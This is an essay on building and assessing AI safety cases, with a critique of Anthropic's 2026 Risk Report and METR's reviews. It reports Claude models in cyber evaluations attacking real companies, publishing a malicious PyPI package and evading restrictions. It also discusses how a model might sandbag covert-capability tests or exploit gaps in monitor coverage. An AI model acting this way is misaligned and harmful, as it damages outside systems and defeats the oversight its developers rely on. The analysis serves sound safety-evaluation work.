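The calculation needs the probability that each premise is true, and the 95% in the charity's upper bound is not that probability. The result is a floor because the agent might be safe enough even if a premise is false. If the trustees are only 95% sure that the five premises are sufficient, this sixth doubt lowers the floor to 70%.

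Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both methods on a fragment of a safety case. The main claim was that deploying an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk because the system lacked the necessary abilities. With either method, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of the fragment's seven components to be 95% confident in its conclusion. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about future events, and harder still for a complete case. They caution that the result applies to an argument whose independent claims are all needed, and that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

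A developer can also make a weaker claim and support it with a stronger argument. Barrett and colleagues contrast "poses no cyber risk" with a claim that harm above a stated size has at most a stated probability. Confidence in the argument still matters. Suppose a developer claims that the risk of a catastrophe is at most 0.1% and is 95% sure the argument is right. If the risk is 2% when the argument is wrong, the overall risk could be 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. More than half of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, which lowering the 0.1% figure would not reduce.

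### Two arguments with one assumption

Additional arguments for a claim reduce doubt only to the extent that they can fail independently. Suppose the charity has two arguments that the agent does not leak on ordinary requests: tests found no leaks, and neither did red-team campaigns. Each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they were independent, there would be a 1% chance that both were wrong.

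Both arguments, however, assume that the agent behaves the same way when it is being tested. Suppose this assumption has a 5% chance of being false, which accounts for half of each argument's 10% chance of failing. If the assumption holds, each argument still has about a 5.3% chance of failing for its own reasons, so the chance that both fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053<sup>2</sup>, or about 5.3%. The second argument has therefore roughly halved the doubt, rather than reducing it to the 1% we would expect if the arguments were independent. A third argument of the same sort would lower it only to 5.0%.

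Evidence that does not depend on the assumption reduces doubt much more. For payment fields, the charity has the database rule, which works whether or not the agent recognizes a test. If the rule itself carries a 10% doubt, it would cut the remaining doubt from 5.3% to about 0.5%. An author can find shared assumptions by listing each supporting argument's linking assumption and looking for repeats.

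### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, set out a stricter way to build such arguments. They want the justification for deploying a system to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have considered and countered doubts so thoroughly that no credible one remains that could change the decision. The method builds on CAE but allows only five kinds of step. For the charity they might be:

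- concretion, which makes a vague claim precise ("safe enough" becomes a rate and a list of forbidden acts)
- decomposition, which splits a claim into parts (ordinary requests, attackers, payment fields)
- substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another (use next year with tests this year)
- calculation, which derives one value from others (a bound corrected for the disclosures the checker misses)
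- evidence incorporation, which connects a record to a claim (the test log to "no disclosures flagged")

A step may also need side-claims, which state the conditions under which it is valid. In the steps above the evidence, the upper claim must follow logically from the lower claims and side-claims. Evidence can't prove a claim in this way, so assessors judge whether it has enough weight, for example by calculating a likelihood ratio. A database supplier's brochure promising that permissions work has almost no weight, because the supplier would publish it whether or not the promise was true.

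A case is either sound or unsound, and it is sound if every step passes. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only for sound cases. They use these probabilities mainly for less critical systems, where a developer has to decide when to stop working on assurance, and for the doubts that remain at the end.

The method keeps technical theory outside the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by the safety researcher Michael Holloway, in which a teenager asks his father to let a friend, Tim, drive him to a game. The father wants to know that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's case has four parts: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether those are the right four. They would have specialists write a separate theory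 of driving safety among young men, based on statistics and known risk factors. The father's case would then need to show only that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look for defeaters while they build the case, because people who want a system approved tend to notice what supports it. They also want developers to record each defeater with its resolution so that reviewers don't have to raise it again.

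Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, centers a safety case on defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. An author's confidence in the claim grows as the author eliminates them. The method distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim ("a donor has already received someone else's address"). An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence ("the test log leaves out 300 runs that crashed"). An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound ("the sample contained only ten mass mailings").

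The method expresses confidence as a count, such as 7 out of 9 defeaters eliminated. The count is easy to check and helps a reader decide where to look next. But it is a poor measure of safety, because an author who thinks of only three weak defeaters and eliminates them all scores higher than a more imaginative author who eliminates 18 out of 20. The two that remain may also be more serious than the other 18 combined.

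Barrett and colleagues therefore want people outside the company to try to find flaws in the case's reasoning. They propose choosing which defeaters to investigate first based on how much each would lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

Some doubts remain even after this process. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers design a system to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that no mission will have more than two, but three might still occur. The engineers should estimate the likelihood and consequences of this, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and record the decision in the case. Evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", which sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case, and whether the system may be used.

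### The dispute over numbers

In 2017, the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed 12 published techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. The inventors had mostly supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer, and had seldom run controlled experiments or compared results with historical cases. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' own examples and got implausible results from every technique. They concluded that the techniques needed much more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to deploy a critical system.

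Averaging the probabilities of an argument's premises can mislead. If four of the charity's premises each have a probability of 99% and the fifth has 10%, the average is 81%, but the chance that all five are true is below 10%. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this error, but it doesn't fix the more basic problem that somebody made up the 99% figures.

The risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven offer an alternative that needs no probabilities. They grade the knowledge behind a risk estimate as strong, medium or weak. It is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, plenty of reliable data exist, experts broadly agree, and people understand the phenomena well enough to predict them. It is weak if at least one of these conditions clearly fails, and medium in cases between the two. By these criteria, knowledge is strong about the charity's permission rules but weak about how its agent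 behaves when it recognizes a test.

Three grades are easier to defend than "95%", but they don't show how doubts accumulate. The usual rule gives a conclusion the grade of its weakest premise, so an argument with 50 medium premises gets the same grade as one with five. If each premise independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 77% for five premises and 8% for 50. Such calculations are probably most useful for checking whether an argument relies on too many uncertain premises. An author who needs 20 should look for a shorter argument, whatever the exact probabilities are. The combined probability should not go into the main claim's label, because readers would take it for a measurement.

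Barrett and colleagues tried to make the probabilities less arbitrary by using a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own. Their 2025 trial used language models as the experts to estimate the probability of defeaters in the cyber safety case. They consider the procedure reproducible and potentially more transparent than human panels, because a reviewer can rerun it and read the reasoning. They still found it hard to put numbers on confidence, and thought the effort helped more with improving the safety case than with settling on a probability.

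Reproducible estimates can all be wrong in the same way. Language models learn from overlapping text, so ten models on a panel may share the same assumptions and be little more informative than a single expert. As with human experts, the panel's estimates are judgments unless someone has scored its past forecasts.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the company's models as of July 15, contains the most elaborate public argument of this kind. Its misalignment section concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system, Model 2. The blogger Mowshowitz went through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

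Anthropic calls a computation in a model misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that sets out Claude's values. Misalignment is pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is context-dependent if its triggers are narrow enough for tests to miss. It is known if there is reason to think it exists, and severe if it could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or a model copying itself out of the company's control.

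Anthropic then divides the risk from these pathways into three parts: known misalignment, unknown severe pervasive misalignment, and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment. Each part is a product,

risk = *P* × *H* × *U*

where *P* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *H* the expected harm if it does, and *U* the fraction of that harm that the company fails to prevent. Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities, true by definition but of doubtful use, since nobody can measure the terms. Under Anthropic's definition, a misaligned computation need not even be observable. The terms therefore get verbal grades, which Anthropic supports with eight claims. The labels in the last column are judgments, and somebody with the company's records might change a few.

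| Claim | Anthropic's grade | Label by kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Failed search: tests in which models hid reasoning and actions poorly |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Sampling of monitored use, plus judgment about how bad the harm could be |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Failed search, plus extrapolation from earlier models |
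| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low | Judgment, supported by the same searches |
| 5. The company would mitigate harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Judgment, with measured detection rates for some monitors |
| 6. It would mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Judgment |
| 7. The threat modeling is sufficient | No grade | Judgment: a search for further pathways that found none |
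| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low | Judgment |

None of the eight claims rests mainly on a constructive guarantee. This isn't a flaw in itself, because nobody knows how to prove such claims about a large model, but it means the whole case consists of searches and judgments.

Most of the argument also depends on Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities. These are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on, for example by planning without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. Several later claims infer that a kind of misalignment is absent or rare because nobody has seen it, and that inference fails if models can hide the misalignment. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

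The effect is easiest to see in Claim 3, which has four sub-claims. Anthropic considers this misalignment "unlikely" on each of two grounds, its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment. It considers the misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" on each of two others, its experiments with adversarially designed training and its review of how it trained these models. Suppose each "unlikely" argument alone would bring a reader from even odds down to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" one down to 35%. If the four were independent, together they would bring the probability down to 1.8%, which would justify the label "very unlikely". But suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, and that all four arguments are then worthless. The reader would then be back at even odds, so the overall probability would be 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.6%. About three-quarters of that 6.6%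 would come from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which models did poorly at reasoning invisibly, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to act. A model with strong covert abilities might fail such tests on purpose, so the evidence is weakest in the case that matters most. Without a suitable positive control, the label should read "chance of detection unknown". Anthropic lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes only among the section's limitations.

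Claim 5 raises the same problem of shared causes. Anthropic argues that a model would need many harmful attempts to succeed, and that its monitors would catch at least one. One monitor examines a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. If it flagged half of the harmful actions it examined, it would catch each attempt 12.5% of the time and at least one of 20 attempts 93% of the time. The 93% figure assumes that misses are random. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. If the model made all 20 attempts in those gaps, the monitor would catch none of them. A second filtering stage, which removes false alarms, also discarded most of the true positives in two of Anthropic's tests.

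Mowshowitz accepts most of the conclusions for current models but finds many of the arguments weak. On Claim 6, he replies that if pervasive misalignment had gone unnoticed, the company's picture of its models would be badly wrong, so mitigation would be unlikely. He also rejects Claim 7, arguing that answers to eight listed dangers are good evidence about unlisted ones only if the company did not design its defenses with those eight in mind.

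### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says its arguments probably still support "very low", but it chose the higher rating out of caution because its uncertainty had grown.

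The arguments do not support "very low" even if their claims are correct. The total risk includes the risk from engineered misalignment, which is "low" according to Claim 8, and a sum cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz makes this point and adds that Anthropic appears to have no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". Without one, readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. They also can't tell whether the risk rose at all or the company just became less sure of its estimate. A label with separate fields for the claim and the confidence would distinguish a rise in risk from a loss of confidence.

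### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both 2026 reports. The February report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR reviewed the survey and thought the results gave little information about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, their framing could influence the answers, and METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected to the argument itself, saying the report overlooked the danger that AI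 could greatly accelerate AI research well before fully automating it.

The miscount matters more for trust than for the arithmetic. Even if all 16 people had answered no to a question, up to 17% of similar staff might have answered yes (95% confidence). With 15 answers, the bound is 18%. Both figures describe what staff believe, so the survey should carry the label "judgment", along with the number of people who answered.

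METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, namely METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic prepared changes in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one anticipating the revision. METR asked for a larger survey with finer answer options, and for other evidence that would give earlier warning.

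The August report does contain a more objective measure, a test called CoBench of how many of Anthropic's past internal problems a model can diagnose. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them. Anthropic thinks 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff, but that threshold is a judgment, not a test result. Other parts of the section still have little evidence behind them. For example, the estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10% comes from one interview.

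Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument about misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

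The sharpest disagreement is about automated research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is met when AI doubles the pace of AI progress by automating the research, and the August report placed the company below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

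METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive internal data, most of which outsiders can't check. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR based its conclusion on internal measurements, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgment, and a public document should label the conclusion accordingly.

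In its reviews of both reports, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low but disputed part of the argument for it. A developer that quoted only the agreement would imply that METR had endorsed the argument. In the February review, METR reached the same conclusion by a different route rather than endorsing Anthropic's argument.

### Missing hazard analysis and missing science

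Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the form of the safety case without the work that normally comes before it. The most important part of that work is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could do harm. In one common method, a team takes each function of the system and asks what would happen if it were missing, excessive, late or directed at the wrong target. The team then traces the causes and consequences of each hazard it finds and assigns someone to deal with it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the resulting list as evidence, and the safety case has to show that a competent team produced it by accepted methods.

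Anthropic's eight pathways start from a model that acts against its developers' intentions, and the section excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. As far as Claim 7 shows, the pathways don't come from a hazard analysis, which would start from the harm, such as corrupted safety research, and include every cause of it. For the charity, a hazard analysis of the function "send an email" would probably identify the wrong recipient, the mass mailing and the scanned bank form, none of which requires a thief or a scheming agent.

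Alignment researchers can reply that these methods presuppose science that does not yet exist for AI. Engineers can analyze a braking system part by part because they know how each part fails and roughly how often. Nobody knows this about a language model's components. Assurance 2.0 also depends on prior knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby write that much of the knowledge a case relies on already exists, and that the case's job is to select it. Jon's father can cite decades of accident statistics about young drivers, but Anthropic has no established theory of when misalignment that stays hidden in training appears in use, and had to argue the point inside its own case. Standards would help, but as Barrett and colleagues note, frontier AI has no equivalent of the standards that tell car and aircraft engineers how much assurance is enough.

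The reply explains why a developer can't estimate how often a model will misbehave for reasons inside the network, so premises about that rate will have to be labeled "judgment" for now. But it doesn't justify omitting a hazard analysis of everything around the model, including its permissions, its monitors, the people who approve its work and the company that built its tests. Engineers don't need new science to list how those parts could fail, because they already understand them well.

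## How overclaims enter published reports and what catches them

Authors can build a sound safety case and still overclaim when they publish it, by writing something stronger or wider than their evidence supports. This seldom requires lying. A tester writes a log entry, a colleague shortens it for the results chapter, and someone else shortens that for the summary. Each of them may drop words that limited the claim. The table lists five recurring steps and how each would affect the charity's results.

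| Step | What the records support | What the summary claims |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the scope | The launch version disclosed nothing in 10,000 tasks drawn from past staff requests | The agent disclosed nothing in testing |
| Turning "not observed" into "does not" | Six teams found no way to trick the agent in three days | Outsiders cannot trick the agent |
| Putting mixed results under one rating | Few or no disclosures on ordinary requests; almost no evidence on mass mailings | Disclosure risk: low |
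| Merging the model with its safeguards | The database blocks the agent's account from the payment fields | The agent does not look at payment details |
| Explaining the threshold afterwards | The upper bound is 3.75 in 10,000, and nobody set a limit before the tests | The disclosure rate is within acceptable limits |

### What Anthropic's models did and what they believed

Anthropic's first explanation of three security incidents went beyond its evidence, and the company later publicly corrected it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar.

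Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes what the search found. In each case, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's network and find secret information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

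Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and wrote that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation". Its evidence for that belief was the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. Nobody had yet tested whether these self-reports were reliable, so the claim about belief needed the label "judgment".

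On September 9, Anthropic withdrew this reading, saying it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It instead attributed the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions.

By then, researchers had shown each piece of output in the Mythos 5 incident transcript, by itself, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since the copies had not read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access.

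A second experiment is more informative because it changed the evidence given to the model. Researchers edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real, and reran the model from there. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs.

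These results do not show that Mythos 5 knew the truth. When researchers inserted a line stating that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, as one would expect if it had at least half believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its examination of the model's internal signals gave only weakly suggestive results. The September account is better supported because most of it describes what the model did under changed conditions, though its remaining claims about the model's beliefs are still a judgment.

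The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped attacking without being told to. In its July account, Anthropic also listed this as a reason for "cautious optimism", while warning that three incidents were too few for firm conclusions. When researchers later reran the model from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

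The company explains its first analysis partly by its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. A label would not have delayed disclosure, because it would have taken only one more sentence: "We infer this from the models' written reasoning and have not tested whether that reasoning reflects what they believed."

### Finding the same four incidents again

The July search also missed an incident because it did not cover a set of transcripts in which models turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April, which was true only of the transcripts searched.

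Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. According to Anthropic, this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding four out of four sounds like a perfect score, but four cases are very few. If the search detects each incident with probability *d*, and independently, it finds all four with probability *d*<sup>4</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

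*d* = 0.05<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 0.47

At 95% confidence, the result therefore shows only that the search detects at least about 47% of such incidents. At that rate, it would have a 53% chance of missing one further incident and an 8% chance of missing all of four further incidents. Treating every detection rate as equally likely at first, as in the example of the planted leak, gives a lower chance of missing one further incident, one in six.

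Even the 47% figure holds only if the four known incidents are representative of any that remain unknown. All four happened in exercises that one outside partner built, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the larger search. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having other staff plant invented incidents of many kinds in the logs as positive controls. If they planted 30 and the search found them all, the lower bound on its detection rate would be about 90%.

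The words "of similar or greater severity" also matter, because a report that shortened the September finding to "there were no other incidents" would have needed a correction a month later. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considers much less severe. In one category, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.

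### Further cases, with a check for each step

Writers easily drop the scope of a claim because the sentence usually reads better without it. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for a single correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version that asks for every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format it used, but a reader who remembered only the two equal scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

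A summary can also omit which version of a system was tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Apollo did not test the released version, so its warning did not apply directly to that model, and Anthropic's belief that the released model would have done better was a judgment. To catch such omissions, a reviewer can check that each summary sentence keeps every limit in its label's scope field.

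The same document can say "we found none" in one place and overstate it as "there are none" in another. In the introduction to its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". Later, it wrote that it had found "no evidence" of attempts to evade oversight. The later wording is safer because researchers had studied only three of the four incidents in depth. An author can search a draft for "never", "cannot" and "does not", and check whether a constructive guarantee or a complete record supports each one. A full transcript can support such a claim about what a model did, but not about why it did it.

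OpenAI's persuasion rating for GPT-4o put mixed results under one label. The company had measured how much the model's output changed people's political opinions. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's preregistered thresholds put the voice version at low risk, while the text version "marginally" crossed from low to medium. The heading read "Persuasion Score: Medium". The model's articles were no more persuasive overall than those by human professionals, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons. Its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. The other risk categories that OpenAI tracked were all low, so the marginal text result also made the model's overall rating medium.

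Taking the highest rating is a sensible rule for deciding on safeguards because it errs on the side of caution. But as a description of the evidence, "medium" overstated the risk from voice. Averaging the ratings could instead have hidden the text result. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by printing the separate ratings and the rule beside the label: "Medium (text marginally medium, voice low; highest rating used)."

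Samadi also warns that readers who see only the results with safeguards on may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoids this by reporting how often prompt injection succeeded with and without safeguards.

Authors can also describe several safeguards as if they were one. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behavior in the three incidents. In September, it published separate results for three kinds of protection.

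| Protection | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged; would have stopped it | Over 40% of turns flagged; would have stopped it | Over 40% of turns flagged; would have stopped it |
| Automatic approval check in the coding tool Claude Code | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
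| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed it | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the model put the harm into words |

The July sentence was right about the classifiers but would have been wrong about the approval check, which might not have stopped the research model. It would also have been wrong about the monitor, which was misled by Mythos 5's talk of a simulation. When researchers showed the monitor only the model's actions, without its reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. An author can catch this kind of merging by naming the safeguard in every such claim and giving the result without that safeguard.

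*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) discusses problems with thresholds at length. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had written that one set of biology questions had become too easy to be used to rule out dangerous ability. In its Claude 4 report, it wrote that the models scored below the threshold on that test and did not repeat the warning. OpenAI concluded that its models lacked dangerous hacking ability partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them and OpenAI had not stated what share would be enough. Companies can guard against such problems by writing down the threshold, the reason for it and the date before anyone sees the results.

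### From "it lacks the ability" to "the safeguards work"

Stein-Perlman's wider complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic cited test results to show that their models were not too dangerous, but mostly did not explain why the results showed this. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests, but placed the model "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain how it decided which side of the line the model was on. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, though on one of the six the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

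Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of underestimating their models by testing them poorly. On part of one research benchmark, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, although Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged choosing striking examples, so they do not show how common the problem was. But a claim that a model can't do something depends on how thoroughly the model was tested, and a change of method that raises its score nearly fivefold is enough to undermine that claim.

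The research group Epoch AI agreed that the biology tests provided little information. Largely for that reason, it concluded that they gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stronger protections based on the tests. These positions are compatible because weak tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous, and a developer may reasonably take precautions when it doesn't know. A claim that a model was safe without those protections needed better evidence.

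By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their position and said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists who wanted biological weapons. They based their safety claims on filters that block dangerous answers and on security against model theft.

As a result, readers now needed evidence about whether attackers had gotten past the filters and whether thieves would break into the company, rather than whether testers had failed to bring out an ability. Anthropic and OpenAI described their filters and gave fairly good evidence that they were robust. Google DeepMind's report did not state that the company used filters on answers, and xAI did not explain how well its filters worked.

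Anthropic claimed that its security protected against most attempts to steal the model, but its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model. The company had added that exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard. Readers can learn of such a change only if the developer keeps old versions of its standard public.

### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. It has 28 criteria in six categories: which threat the test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how the model's ability was elicited, how the model performed, how people performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. Developers can use the criteria when writing a report, and outsiders can use them to judge one.

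Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases, two analysts scored each test separately, the three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies could comment. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison wholly or in part, so most of what STREAM asks for was feasible. Individual tests did much worse. The best-documented test met, at least in part, 5 of 19 applicable criteria in the Gemini report, 11 of 20 in the o3 report and 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report.

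No report met the remaining seven criteria. One requires conditions that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, the last field in the labels proposed here. Others require a sample question and full details of elicitation. All three reports predate the standard, and McCaslin worked on both the standard and the comparison, so the scores are more useful for identifying gaps in the reports than for judging the companies.

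A complete report can still contain an overclaim. STREAM checks whether the developer connected its conclusion to the evidence, but a reader has to judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

Some guidance comes from developers themselves. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. It also explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. In guidance connected with its grants for research on users' wellbeing, Anthropic asks researchers to compare automated graders with human experts, report how often they agree, read a sample of transcripts by hand, and explain how simulated users may differ from real ones. These are good rules, but following them is voluntary.

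Corrections need rules too. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced incorrect numbers in its Claude 4 system card and recorded the change in a log at the front (Anthropic, 2025). The correct numbers had appeared four weeks earlier in a document about another model, but readers of the original card had no sign of the error until the correction.

### Whether rules reduce spin in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for much longer and call it spin, meaning wording that makes a result look better than it is. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials published in December 2006 whose main result was not statistically significant, and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts. In a later experiment, they gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials, either with spin or rewritten without it. Clinicians who read the versions with spin rated the treatment about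 0.7 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10.

Checklists seem to have made medical papers more complete without stopping selective reporting. The best known is CONSORT, which lists what authors should report about a randomized trial. In a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals that endorsed CONSORT. In 58 of them, the authors had left out outcomes they had planned to report or added new ones without saying so. Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

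Asking authors to remove spin may not help much either. The journal BMJ Open tested this in a randomized trial, sending the request to some authors while they revised their papers. Spin remained in 31 of 54 abstracts in that group and 34 of 54 in the group that received no request. The rate was 6 percentage points lower with the request, but the confidence interval runs from 24 points lower to 13 points higher.

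Preregistration, in which researchers publish their main outcome and method of analysis before they have results, looks more promising. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on antidepressants with the US drug regulator's files. About a tenth of the disappointing trials of older drugs had been reported as disappointing in journals, compared with nearly half for newer drugs.

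Both comparisons suggest that a dated record helps when somebody checks it against the published version, though neither was an experiment and much else changed in those years. COMPare found so many discrepancies because the journals had not done that check themselves.

The preregistration for an AI test should include the main measure, the threshold, the rules for excluding runs and the result that would change the developer's mind. In the GPT-4o case, preregistration prevented OpenAI from moving the threshold after it saw the results, but OpenAI could still base the rating for both formats on a marginal result in one.

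### Outside evaluators

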